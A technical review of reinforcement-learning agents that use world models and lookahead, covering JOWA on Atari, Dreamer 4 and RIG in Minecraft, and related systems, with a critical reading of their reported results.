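*Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2024) presents JOWA, a world-action model that plays 15 Atari games with a single network. JOWA trained entirely offline, on recordings of an older agent learning to play. It converts each screen into 36 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of image pieces. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, predicts the next screen's tokens, the reward and whether the game will end. The same transformer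 also estimates $\hat{Q}$, the total future reward to expect from each action.

Without lookahead, JOWA simply takes the action with the highest $\hat{Q}$. With lookahead, it uses beam search, which extends only a few of the best paths at each step. The horizon is two steps and the beam width, the number of paths kept, is between two and four. With a width of two, JOWA proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the two actions with the highest $\hat{Q}$ on the current screen and predicts the next screen and reward for each.
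2. On each imagined screen it again takes the two best actions and predicts their results, which gives four paths and six predictions in total.
3. It scores each path and plays the first action of the best one.

The score adds the two predicted rewards to the value of the best action on the last imagined screen:

$$\hat{r}_0 + \gamma\,\hat{r}_1 + \gamma^2 \max_a \hat{Q}(\hat{o}_2, a)$$

The weighting factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. JOWA repeats each action for four frames, so the search covers eight frames of play.

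Cheng and colleagues tested three sizes of JOWA with and without this search. The scores use the human scale again and average the middle half of the 15 games, which limits the influence of extreme results:

| Version | Without lookahead | With lookahead | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million parameters | 27.1% | 37.1% | 10.0 |
| 70 million parameters | 45.1% | 47.6% | 2.5 |
| 150 million parameters | 50.8% | 78.9% | 28.1 |

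Each row uses the same trained network and changes only how it picks actions, so the comparison is clean in that respect. The best other agents in the paper, which choose actions without a search, scored about 50%. Nearly all of the largest JOWA's lead over them therefore comes from lookahead.

The gains from lookahead don't follow a clear trend with model size, and the middle model hardly benefits. In both possible comparisons, the next larger model without lookahead beat the smaller model with it. The researchers chose the beam width separately for each game, using three for some games with 18 actions and four for others. If they made these choices after seeing the scores, the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

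JOWA learned $\hat{Q}$ only from recorded play, so it could not correct errors in $\hat{Q}$ by playing. Unlike MuZero's policy, $\hat{Q}$ was also never trained on search results. Lookahead therefore had more errors left to fix, which probably explains why the largest JOWA gained more from lookahead than MuZero did in Atari.

Cheng and colleagues also compared their beam search with Monte Carlo tree search, using the largest JOWA on seven games where it did poorly without lookahead:

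| | No lookahead | Tree search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | −2% | 22.1% | 37.8% |
| Average of the middle half | 3% | 13.4% | 23.7% |
| Frames per second | 10.8 | 0.12 | 1.26 |

Beam search was about ten times as fast as tree search and scored higher, though it still made the agent more than eight times slower than it was without lookahead. The mean exaggerates the gain, because about two-thirds of the increase from −2% to 37.8% comes from one game, Time Pilot, where JOWA went from far below random play to slightly above it. Choosing games with poor initial results also favors any method that changes the agent's behavior. In Carnival, where JOWA was already better than the human tester, both searches lowered the score.

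The result is weak evidence about tree search in general. MuZero's tree search uses a trained policy network to direct the simulations. JOWA has no such network, so the researchers used a formula to convert $\hat{Q}$ into probabilities. They found that the outcome was very sensitive to the settings, and they found none that worked reasonably well on the other eight games.

### When the value function misjudges predicted states

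Most lookahead agents predict only a few steps ahead, then use a learned value function to estimate how good the last predicted state is. Even if the world model predicts that state fairly well, the agent can still choose badly, because the value function may never have been trained on predicted states. A predicted screen can contain small flaws that never occur in real screens, and the value function's output is then close to arbitrary. Like errors in the world model, these errors bias the agent toward actions it overestimates, because it picks the action with the highest estimated total.

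Smith and Wellman (2023), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, tested this explanation in Harvest, a game in which two players pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. One agent learned from real play alone. Another looked one step ahead when choosing its moves, both while learning and when tested. In two further versions, the agents first practiced on experience generated by the world model, so their value functions encountered predicted states early. The average scores were:

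| Training | No lookahead | One-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Real play only | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| Imagined practice first, then real play | 31.2 | 44.1 |

Lookahead cut the score of the agent that had never trained on predictions by more than half, but the best agent used lookahead after training on them. That training alone raised the score by only eight points, so it doesn't account for the whole improvement.

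This explanation is incomplete. Smith and Wellman also tried an agent that mixed imagined and real experience from the start, without the initial practice. It scored only 12.4, even though its value function also trained on predicted states. Timing may matter, because an agent that looks ahead with a bad value function plays badly early on and then learns from those bad games.

Imagined practice was also less effective with a poor world model. Lookahead alone scored 6.3, lookahead after practice scored 21.0, and practice without lookahead scored 26.1. Each result averages five training runs, and some of them varied widely.

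MuZero avoids part of this problem by training its value estimates on the latent states that its own dynamics network predicts. But it trains them only on states that follow actions the agent took, so the estimates can be poor after moves it rarely makes. Hamrick and colleagues showed this weakness by replacing tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once. An agent that then chose the action with the highest value did much worse than one that followed the policy without searching. This happened even with an exact simulator, so the errors must have come from the value function.

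MuZero's normal search rarely has this problem, because the policy steers it toward familiar moves. JOWA is similarly protected because it considers only the actions with the highest $\hat{Q}$. Its value estimates also weren't trained on predicted screens during the main training, yet lookahead improved its average scores, so the mismatch isn't always harmful. Its two-step horizon probably helps, since the predictions have little time to drift.

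If the value function limits the search, improving it should help even when the policy stays the same. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) reports a test of this with AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which searches an exact simulator. Replacing AlphaZero's value function with a more accurate one reduced errors in two games at every amount of search tested.

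Search also can't make up for a value function and policy that fail in new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on a few Minipacman mazes and tested it on others. Searching with an exact simulator helped somewhat, but the agents still performed well below agents trained on the new kind of maze.

### Atari results since 2025

Agents that search are still among the strongest on Atari. One common test, Atari 100k, allows an agent only 100,000 moves of practice in each of 26 games. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), EfficientZero V2 held the record. It runs Monte Carlo tree search before every move. But agents also do well on this test without lookahead. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) cites several whose policies were trained in imagination. It is unclear from the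 record how much of EfficientZero V2's score comes from searching during play.

Better search can still raise scores in the MuZero family. *OptionZero* (2025) lets the search treat up to three moves as a single step. An agent that used these longer steps only in its search reached a mean of 1,008% on 26 Atari games, about 85 percentage points more than the same agent without them. In Gopher, which requires precise timing, it also did better than a version that carried out the three-move sequences without searching in between. The longer steps changed the search during both training and play, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain either.

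*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) used search to train agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The agents then played without search, using only the policy network, because searching during play would have made it harder to tell how good the learned policies were.

The clearest comparisons of MuZero on Atari with and without search during play still seem to be from 2019 and 2020. Those agents trained for a very long time, so their policies had time to learn what the search found. After only 100,000 moves, a policy may have learned less from the search, so searching during play could help more.

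The computation lookahead requires also affects which agents use it. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) notes that lookahead is especially slow with large transformer models, and that researchers generally prefer to train a policy beforehand on observations the model generates.

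## Dreamer 4: practising in imagination, acting without lookahead

Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that plays Minecraft, is the strongest argument for training in imagination instead of using lookahead. Its policy practices inside a learned world model, then acts on what it sees without running rollouts. It was the first agent to mine diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings of people playing. Its developers didn't test whether adding lookahead would improve its play, but experiments on related agents offer some evidence.

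### Earlier agents that practiced in imagination

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy entirely inside a learned copy of a level from the shooter Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. This world model learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next latent vector and whether the player dies. The policy then survived about 1,100 time steps in the real game, more than the 750 that count as solving the level.

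Some early policies exploited the model by moving in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish in the air, so model exploitation is a problem for training in imagination as well as for lookahead. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced it by making the model's predictions more random. With very little randomness, the policy survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than random play. At the best randomness setting, it survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

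They also showed that a world model can help a policy without any rollouts. In a car-racing game, a policy that received only the compressed current frame scored 632. When it also received the internal memory of the network that predicts the next frame, it scored 906.

*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) extended training in imagination to 26 Atari games. Its system, SimPLe, repeatedly plays the real game, updates a video-prediction model and practises inside that model. It makes about 100,000 real moves and 15 million imagined ones. Because prediction errors compound, its imagined rollouts usually last only 50 moves, and each starts from a randomly chosen moment of real play. At the end of each rollout, SimPLe estimates the future reward instead of simulating further. Rollouts of 25 moves worked about as well, and rollouts of 100 were slightly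 worse.

SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow, a leading model-free agent, in nearly all the games. When other researchers retuned Rainbow for such short training, each agent did better than the other in 13 of the 26 games. Kaiser and colleagues suggested using the model for planning but left that to future work.

### How Dreamer 4 predicts Minecraft

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, whose world model consists of two transformers with 2 billion parameters in total.

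The smaller one, the tokenizer, compresses each frame of 640 by 360 pixels into 8,192 numbers, about 84 times fewer than in the raw image. The researchers train it to reconstruct the whole image with up to 90% of it hidden. They found that this made the generated videos more consistent in space.

The larger one, the dynamics model, receives up to 192 compressed frames (9.6 seconds of play) along with the player's mouse and keyboard actions, and predicts the next compressed frame. It works by diffusion, which means that it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. If $z$ is the clean frame and $n$ is pure noise, the partly cleaned frame at signal level $s$ is

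$$z_s = (1-s)\,n + s\,z$$

and generation moves $s$ from 0 to 1. A typical diffusion model needs 64 or more passes through the network to do this, which is far too slow for millions of imagined frames. Dreamer 4 needs four, thanks to a training objective called shortcut forcing, which combines two ideas.

The "shortcut" is that the network also receives the size of the step it should take. It learns the smallest steps from real frames. For a larger step, it learns to match the result of two steps half that size. For example, it learns to take a step of one-quarter by matching two steps of one-eighth, and four one-quarter steps complete a frame.

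The "forcing" part deals with compounding error. Each frame in a training sequence gets its own amount of noise, so the network learns to predict from a flawed history, which is what it has in a rollout. During generation, Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to the past frames so that small mistakes in them matter less. It trains the network to output the clean frame instead of the direction from noise to frame, because predicting the direction produced subtle errors that built up over long videos.

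An ordinary version of the model generated 0.8 frames per second, and its video scored 306 on a standard measure of distance from real video. Cutting the model to four passes raised the distance to 875, and adding the shortcut objective lowered it to 329. With all the other improvements, the distance fell to 57, and the model generates 21 frames per second on a single H100 GPU, slightly faster than Minecraft's 20.

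Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside Dreamer 4's world model. The model simulated 14 of them correctly, while the best earlier Minecraft model simulated five. But Dreamer 4's model has no access to anything older than 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes blur or turn into something else.

### Learning what the controls do

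Minecraft video is plentiful online, but hardly any of it records which keys the player pressed. To find out how much action data the model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of their recordings but supplied the actions for only some of them. They scored its predictions on a scale where 0% matches a model trained with no actions and 100% matches one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. Even ten hours gave 53% and 75%.

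In another test, the model was trained with actions only from the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It still reached 76% and 80% in the game's two other dimensions, which look very different and appeared in training only as unlabeled video. These results measure the accuracy of predicted video. The policy still needs recorded actions because it starts by imitating them.

### Reinforcement learning inside the model

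Once the world model can predict video, the researchers add inputs that specify a task, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. The network learns to predict the recorded player's actions and whether the task has been completed, which serves as the reward. The task inputs can influence the policy but not the predicted video. Otherwise the model might learn that an agent told to find iron usually finds iron, whatever it does.

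The policy then trains in rollouts that start from moments in the recordings. The network predicts the rewards during each rollout and estimates those that would come after it. An action becomes more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The size of the difference doesn't affect the update, so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate training.

A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy it started from. Hafner and colleagues say this restricts the policy to reasonable behavior. The penalty probably also limits model exploitation, since a world model trained on human play is least reliable in situations that people never get into. The world model doesn't change during this phase.

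When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, it encodes the current frame and the policy outputs an action directly, without a rollout. The world model generates 21 frames per second on one GPU, so imagining one second of play would take about a second. Comparing several futures before each action would therefore be hard in real time.

### Mining diamonds

To mine a diamond, a player must collect wood, craft a series of tools, find and smelt iron, and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned only from the 2,541 hours of recordings, which OpenAI collected from paid players, and never practised in the real game. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 games of 60 minutes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory.

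The table shows how often each agent reached selected milestones:

| Milestone | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 0.1% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
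| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

All the baselines use behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from 270,000 hours of web video with automatically generated action labels. Gemma 3 is a vision-language model pretrained on far more data than the others. "Imitation from world model" is Dreamer 4 just before it practices in imagination.

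The last two columns isolate the effect of that practice. It made no difference to the early milestones, which the imitation policy already reached nearly every time. But it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and produced the only diamonds, seven in 1,000 games. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful games from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

Learning to predict video had a larger effect than practicing in imagination. An agent trained by imitation from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games, while one that started from the world model did so in 16.9%. The world model had also seen more of the recordings, since the agent trained from scratch used only the portions relevant to the tasks. Still, a policy that acts without lookahead can evidently get much of a world model's benefit from what the network has learned, as it did in Ha and Schmidhuber's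 racing game.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from practice in imagination, because none of the baselines learned from the recorded rewards without a world model. Some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general, which can favor good actions over bad ones, while imitation copies both.

Dreamer 4 also had help with long-term planning. During the test, it followed a fixed list of 25 subtasks, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds. People had chosen the order, and the agent had to work out how to complete each step. The imitation policy that started from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games with task instructions and 0.1% without them.

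### DWELL: a world model that has to keep learning

Dreamer 4's world model stays fixed while the policy practises. An October 2026 experiment suggests that this can limit how far the policy improves. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai et al., 2026) presents DWELL, which turns a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, into both a world model and a policy. The original network stays frozen, and each role has its own small set of added trainable weights.

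DWELL predicts latent states and never generates images. Its policy reads states in the same format whether they are predicted in imagination or based on real observations in the game. In Sokoban and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole, the policy practises on four-step rollouts. Li and colleagues call this "latent planning", but DWELL uses the rollouts only for training.

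| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 14% | 23% |
| PPO (no world model) | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| GRPO (no world model) | 21% | 19% | 73% |
| LeWorldModel (another latent world model) | 44% | 29% | 29% |
| DWELL | 53% | 51% | 39% |

All the methods in the table start from the same network and have the same budget of real interaction. The Sokoban levels, with one box on a 6-by-6 grid, are much easier than those I2A and DRC played. In Navigation, which involves walking through rooms toward an object, GRPO did far better than DWELL. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent can often choose its next step there from what it currently sees, so predictions add little.

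When the researchers froze the world model after its initial training, the agent at first kept up with the full version in Sokoban and FrozenLake, but it stopped improving while the full version continued to improve. As a policy gets better, it reaches positions that were rare in the world model's training data, and a frozen model can't learn about them. The accuracy of the fixed world model for ScienceWorld fell for the same reason.

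Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human behavior should reduce this problem, but it also keeps the policy close to what people did in the recordings. The agent could not collect new data because the experiment was meant to test learning from recordings alone. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective play in the real game in future work.

DWELL also matched the format of its predictions to the policy. When the world model instead had its own format and a learned converter passed its predictions to the policy, success fell from 53% to 38% in Sokoban and from 51% to 42% in FrozenLake. Training with DWELL took 38–58% fewer GPU-hours than with AdaWorld, a world model that generates images.

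### Second Thoughts: lookahead during practice only

Lookahead can also help a forward policy by giving it better experience to learn from. *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, October 2026) adds a planner to R2-Dreamer, a recent Dreamer-type agent. The planner sometimes chooses the agent's moves in the real environment during training. In the final tests, the policy acts alone.

The planner searches 256 candidate action sequences of eight steps each and refines them four times. To limit model exploitation, the agent then checks the winner with new rollouts. It runs the winning plan four times and the policy's own sequence four times, and follows the plan only if

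$$\bar{G}_{\text{plan}} - \bar{G}_{\text{policy}} > 2\,s_{\text{policy}}$$

Here $\bar{G}$ is the average predicted return and $s_{\text{policy}}$ is the standard deviation across the four rollouts of the policy's sequence. When the predicted return varies a lot across those rollouts, a plan needs a bigger advantage to replace the policy's actions. The check can't detect an error that affects every rollout in the same way.

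Tran and Yu tested variants of the system on three difficult tasks for a simulated robot arm:

| Version | Hand-insert | Assembly | Disassemble | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49% | 75% | 35% | 53% |
| Planner without the check | 53% | 29% | 14% | 32% |
| Planner available about half the time | 47% | 0% | 1% | 16% |
| Exploration bonus, no planner | 17% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| R2-Dreamer alone | 13% | 0% | 12% | 8% |

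The exploration bonus is an extra imagined reward for states where different actions lead to different predicted returns. The full system uses it until the agent begins to succeed, but the bonus alone did not help. The large improvement came from the planner, but only when it was available nearly all the time and the agent could reject its plans. The full system's advantage over R2-Dreamer was much smaller on five standard control tasks, where it averaged 546 points and R2-Dreamer averaged 522.

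These gains resemble those of MuZero, whose search also helped most during training. Dreamer 4's policy learned from recordings, so it trained without help from search.

### Would lookahead make a Dreamer agent play better?

Researchers often decide separately for each game whether to plan with a world model or use it to train a policy in imagination. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026), for instance, plans in Flappy Bird but trains a policy in imagination for Atari Boxing. Hafner and colleagues report no version of Dreamer 4 that looks ahead while playing. Given a list of subtasks, their agent occasionally completes a task of more than 20,000 actions without lookahead. It obtains an iron pickaxe in 29% of games and a diamond in 0.7%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the results don't show whether lookahead would help.

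Tran and Yu come close to testing this on their own agents. They restored 1,800 saved situations from the robot tasks and let the agent continue for 50 steps from each, with and without the planner. The policy alone failed in 1,054 and succeeded in 746. With the planner and its check, 44 of the failures became successes and 13 of the successes became failures, a net gain of 1.7 percentage points. Without the check, 25 failures became successes and 31 successes became failures, so lookahead slightly lowered the success rate. The planner had transformed training but did little for an agent already in the middle of a task, though 50 steps may be too short for its full effect to appear.

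Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, report larger gains for the original Dreamer of 2019. Their method starts from action sequences that the policy proposes. It then uses the world model to calculate how small changes to each action would affect the predicted return, and adjusts the actions accordingly. They compared it with a more common planner, which samples many sequences and keeps the best:

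| Control task | Dreamer alone | With Dream-MPC | With sampling planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 134 | 147 | 12 |
| Cheetah | 751 | 836 | 674 |
| Hopper | 182 | 298 | 43 |
| Walker | 575 | 632 | 638 |

Dream-MPC improved the average score on every task, but the sampling planner made Dreamer worse on three of the four. Each figure comes from three training runs, and the results vary widely, so the small difference on Acrobot means little. Dreamer also learned faster with Dream-MPC, which suggests that the planner was used during training too. If so, the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from lookahead during play.

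Spieler and Behnke tested two other agents with and without lookahead. TD-MPC2 normally uses a planner to choose its actions, and its average score on a set of control tasks fell from 657 to 367 when its policy acted alone. BMPC trains its policy to imitate a planner, and adding Dream-MPC to the trained policy raised the average score on six tasks with image observations by only about 7%. As with JOWA and MuZero, lookahead seems to help most when the policy has not already learned what the planner would do. Dreamer 4's policy learned from imagined rollouts but never from a planner's choices, so it is hard to say which of these agents it would resemble.

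## RIG: reviewing imagined frames before acting in Minecraft

*RIG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent that generates the frames it expects to see next, reviews them in writing, and can change its planned action before taking it. Unlike Dreamer 4, RIG generates these frames during play. Versions with and without the review step started from the same network and received a real frame after every action. The version with review collected more than twice as many items, but it had also received extra training, so lookahead may account for only part of the difference.

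### One network for text, actions and images

RIG starts from Janus (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a model with 1.3 billion parameters that can both interpret and generate images. Janus uses a separate image encoder for each task, because interpreting an image mostly requires knowing what is in it, while generating one requires fine detail. Both encoders feed the same transformer.

The transformer works on a single sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word. Each image token used for drawing is one of 16,384 learned patterns and covers a patch of about 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 384 by 384 pixels takes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. To draw a frame, the transformer generates these tokens one at a time, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

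At each step, RIG receives the task, its previous action $a_{t-1}$ and the current frame $o_t$. It then produces written reasoning $y_t$, an action and a predicted next frame, in that order:

$$(y_t,\ \hat{a}_t,\ \hat{o}_{t+1}) = F(\text{task},\ a_{t-1},\ o_t)$$

The action is also text. For example, "forward, sprint, camera:[0,10]" means holding down the forward and sprint keys while turning the view ten degrees to the right. Like a human player, RIG has only the screen, the keyboard and the mouse. It gets no hidden information about the game and no shortcut commands for crafting.

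Since every output is a token, one training objective covers all of them. The network learns to give a high probability to each correct token $x_i$, given the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

RIG generates its reasoning before the action, so the reasoning can influence the action, and generates the predicted frame afterward, so the prediction can depend on that action. In RIG-basic, the version without lookahead, the frame cannot affect the action before it. RIG-basic is therefore a forward policy, although it has learned to predict frames.

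### A tree that is out of reach

RIG-lookahead feeds its predicted frame back into its own input and continues from there:

1. From the real frame, it writes its reasoning, proposes an action and draws the next frame.
2. It treats the drawn frame as the next observation and can repeat the first step several times. A reserved word marks these steps as imagined, so the network can tell them apart from real ones.
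3. It writes a review of the rollout.
4. It writes a revised action and sends that one to the game.

The network gives the rollout no score and compares no list of candidates. Whatever the imagined frames contribute, they contribute through the review.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to chop down a tree, and a trunk stands directly ahead. RIG first reasons that the camera needs no adjustment, so it proposes to attack the tree. In the imagined next frame, the tree hasn't changed. Hitting a trunk within reach would leave cracks in it, so the unchanged trunk suggests that the agent is too far away. In its review, which begins "Wait! Let's re-observe", RIG reaches the same conclusion and adds that a tree on the right is closer, with flat ground in between. The revised action is to run forward while turning ten degrees to the right.

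Zhao and colleagues gave the same frame and instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can generate images. GPT-4o also proposed an attack and predicted cracks in the trunk, but the attack hit only air. Its convincing picture was harmful because it made a useless action look successful, as the missing wall did in the Sokoban example. In the wider comparison, 98% of RIG's actions were valid, compared with 11% of GPT-4o's. However, RIG had trained on this game and action format, so the gap is weak evidence that lookahead itself helps.

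In another example, RIG first plans to walk straight toward a tree. Its imagined frames show a pit in the way, so it revises the action and goes around the pit to the left.

These examples show how a review can help, but not how often it does. The paper's appendix has another run of what seems to be the same tree scene. In that run, RIG's first reasoning already identifies the trunk as too far away, and RIG picks the same action without rejecting an earlier proposal. So better reasoning about the current frame would avoid at least some of the mistakes that lookahead catches.

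### How RIG learned to review

Recordings of Minecraft contain frames and actions, but no written reasoning and no reviews. Zhao and colleagues added these in stages:

| Stage | Content | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Human play, with camera movements converted to text | 42 hours |
| S1 | Frames and actions from STEVE-1, an existing Minecraft agent | 446,000 samples |
| S2 | Recorded actions with reasoning written by GPT-4o | 200,000 samples |
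| S3 | Failed attempts paired with better ones and a written correction | 27,000 samples |
| S4 | Imagined frames paired with real ones | 38,000 samples |

RIG-basic learned from S0 to S2, and RIG-lookahead then continued with S3 and S4.

In S2, GPT-4o received a frame and the action that followed, and wrote a reason for that action. STEVE-1 had picked its actions without any text, so the reasoning is a justification after the fact. Zhao and colleagues discarded games in which the agent failed the task and kept at most five from any Minecraft world. They also checked part of the reasoning by hand.

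S3 trains the network to do the review. The researchers ran RIG-basic and STEVE-1 from the same starting positions and kept only those where STEVE-1 did better. GPT-4o compared the two attempts, explained what went wrong in RIG-basic's attempt, and justified STEVE-1's actions. Each training example combines RIG-basic's original reasoning, the "Wait!" phrase, and GPT-4o's correction. The training objective includes only the correction, so the network learns to recover from the bad attempt rather than repeat it.

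The frames of the failed attempts in S3 come from the real game, even though the examples present them as imagined. During play, the network reviews frames it generated itself, which may contain errors that no real frame has. S4 reduces this mismatch. RIG first generates a rollout of several actions and frames. The researchers then execute the same actions in the real game, and the network trains to make each imagined frame match the real one. Training on sequences built from its own predictions should also limit compounding error.

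As Zhao and colleagues describe S3, every example contains a bad first attempt, so the network never practices approving a good one and might revise proposals that were fine. They don't report how often the review changes the action, or how often a change makes things worse. Tran and Yu did count this for their planner.

### Results on six tasks

In three of the test tasks, the agent had to collect as much wood, grass or dirt as it could. In the other three, which Zhao and colleagues call exploration tasks, it had to dig to a depth of 7 to 20 blocks, travel at least 300 blocks, or build a tower at least 15 blocks high. The agent played 50 games per task, in worlds that were not in the training data. It chose one action per frame, and the main results are for 3,000 frames, or two and a half minutes of play. It played each task both with bare hands and with iron tools, which break blocks faster.

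The ablation, a comparison of versions that lack particular parts, gives these averages:

| Version | Items, bare hands | Exploration success, bare hands | Items, tools | Exploration success, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 7.7 | 8.4% | 33.4 | 12.6% |
| Actions and frame prediction | 13.2 | 30.3% | 34.7 | 35.3% |
| Actions and reasoning | 21.4 | 34.6% | 42.6 | 28.6% |
| All three (RIG-basic) | 35.6 | 44.1% | 101.1 | 93.4% |
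| RIG-lookahead | 80.2 | 79.6% | 246.6 | 94.1% |

Learning to predict frames raised bare-handed exploration success from 8.4% to 30.3%, even though the agent didn't use the predictions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it helps the agent aim, since a slightly misplaced crosshair can ruin an attempt to mine a block. They say reasoning stops the agent from repeatedly pressing attack to no effect. With tools, adding both frame prediction and reasoning helped far more than their separate gains would suggest.

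RIG-lookahead then more than doubled the number of items in both settings. It also raised bare-handed exploration success by 35 points, while success with tools barely moved. The individual tasks show where these changes came from:

| Task | RIG-basic, bare hands | RIG-lookahead, bare hands | RIG-basic, tools | RIG-lookahead, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 22.2 | 28.3 | 79.4 | 128.7 |
| Grass | 45.9 | 137.5 | 115.3 | 295.6 |
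| Dirt | 38.7 | 74.8 | 108.6 | 315.5 |
| Dig | 29.2% | 65.8% | 85.1% | 95.4% |
| Explore | 65.2% | 84.2% | 100.4% | 84.2% |
| Tower | 37.9% | 88.7% | 94.7% | 102.8% |

Grass accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in items collected bare-handed. Wood, the material in both of the paper's worked examples, rose by only 27%. Breaking a log by hand is slow, so choosing a better tree shortens only part of the work. With tools, the average success rate stayed flat because digging and tower building improved while exploring got worse.

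The success figures need caution because two of them exceed 100%, which is impossible for a success rate. With 50 games per task, a success rate must also be a multiple of 2%, but none of the figures for individual tasks is a whole number. They may be some rescaled measure of progress. A rise from 37.9 to 88.7 is probably still a real improvement, but the difference between 93.4 and 94.1 is not meaningful. The item counts don't have this problem, though the table gives no error ranges for them either.

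### Lookahead or extra training?

RIG-lookahead differs from RIG-basic in both its training data and how it plays, so the gain in the ablation can't all be attributed to lookahead. *RIG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes how little data the lookahead stage needed, and its first version puts S3's 27,000 samples at 0.8 hours of play. But S4 added another 38,000 samples, and the whole lookahead stage took about 280 GPU-hours of training, which adds 40% to the 704 used for RIG-basic.

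The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference. RIG-basic's success rate in bare-handed exploration rose from 24% with a fifth of its training data to 44% with all of it. But S3 and S4 together are about a tenth as large as S1 and S2, so the same amount of ordinary data would have added little.

The content of S3 is a more serious rival explanation. S3 pairs situations where RIG-basic plays badly with the actions of an agent that did better in them. Training on these corrections could improve a network even if it never generated another frame.

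The images themselves are evidence that the extra training changed the network a great deal. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and real images with FID, a statistic that compares the overall look of two sets of images. It fell from 156.5 in RIG-basic to 77.6 in RIG-lookahead. They credit lookahead reasoning, but S4 trains the network directly to match real frames, which is a simpler explanation. Pixel accuracy improved much less. The paper measures it as

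$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. PSNR rose from 17.9 to 18.4, which means that the squared error fell by only about 11%. The frames became much more realistic but only slightly more accurate, and an agent that relies on them to judge distances needs accuracy.

The researchers also varied the number of imagined steps, which partly separates the effect of imagining frames from the effect of training. Item counts rose quickly as RIG imagined more steps. Results varied little between games up to four steps, but more at five. Bare-handed exploration success kept rising and reached 79.58% at five steps, while success with tools peaked at 94.12% at three and then slipped. If the same trained network produced all the results with one or more imagined steps, training can't explain the differences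 among them, so the additional steps must have helped.

The zero-step result is less informative because it seems to come from RIG-basic, a different network, so the jump from zero steps to one combines the effects of the extra training and the first imagined frame. There is no result for RIG-lookahead with its lookahead switched off, which would separate the two effects. Hamrick and colleagues made this kind of comparison for MuZero, as did Cheng and colleagues for JOWA.

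The last row of the ablation table contains the peak values, reached at three and five steps. It therefore appears to use the best number of steps for each setting, which makes lookahead seem somewhat better than it would with one number fixed in advance.

Any benefit from the extra steps may come from the added text rather than the imagined frames. Each imagined step comes with more written reasoning, and language models often do better when they write more before answering. A copy-model control like I2A's would test this by keeping the text and computation but replacing each imagined frame with the current one. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a test.

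The RIG paper attributes the greater variance at five steps to accumulated prediction errors. Memory limits may also contribute, since Janus can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. If the network keeps every frame in full, the real frame and five imagined ones take 6 × 576 = 3,456 tokens, which leaves 640 for the instructions, six rounds of reasoning and the review.

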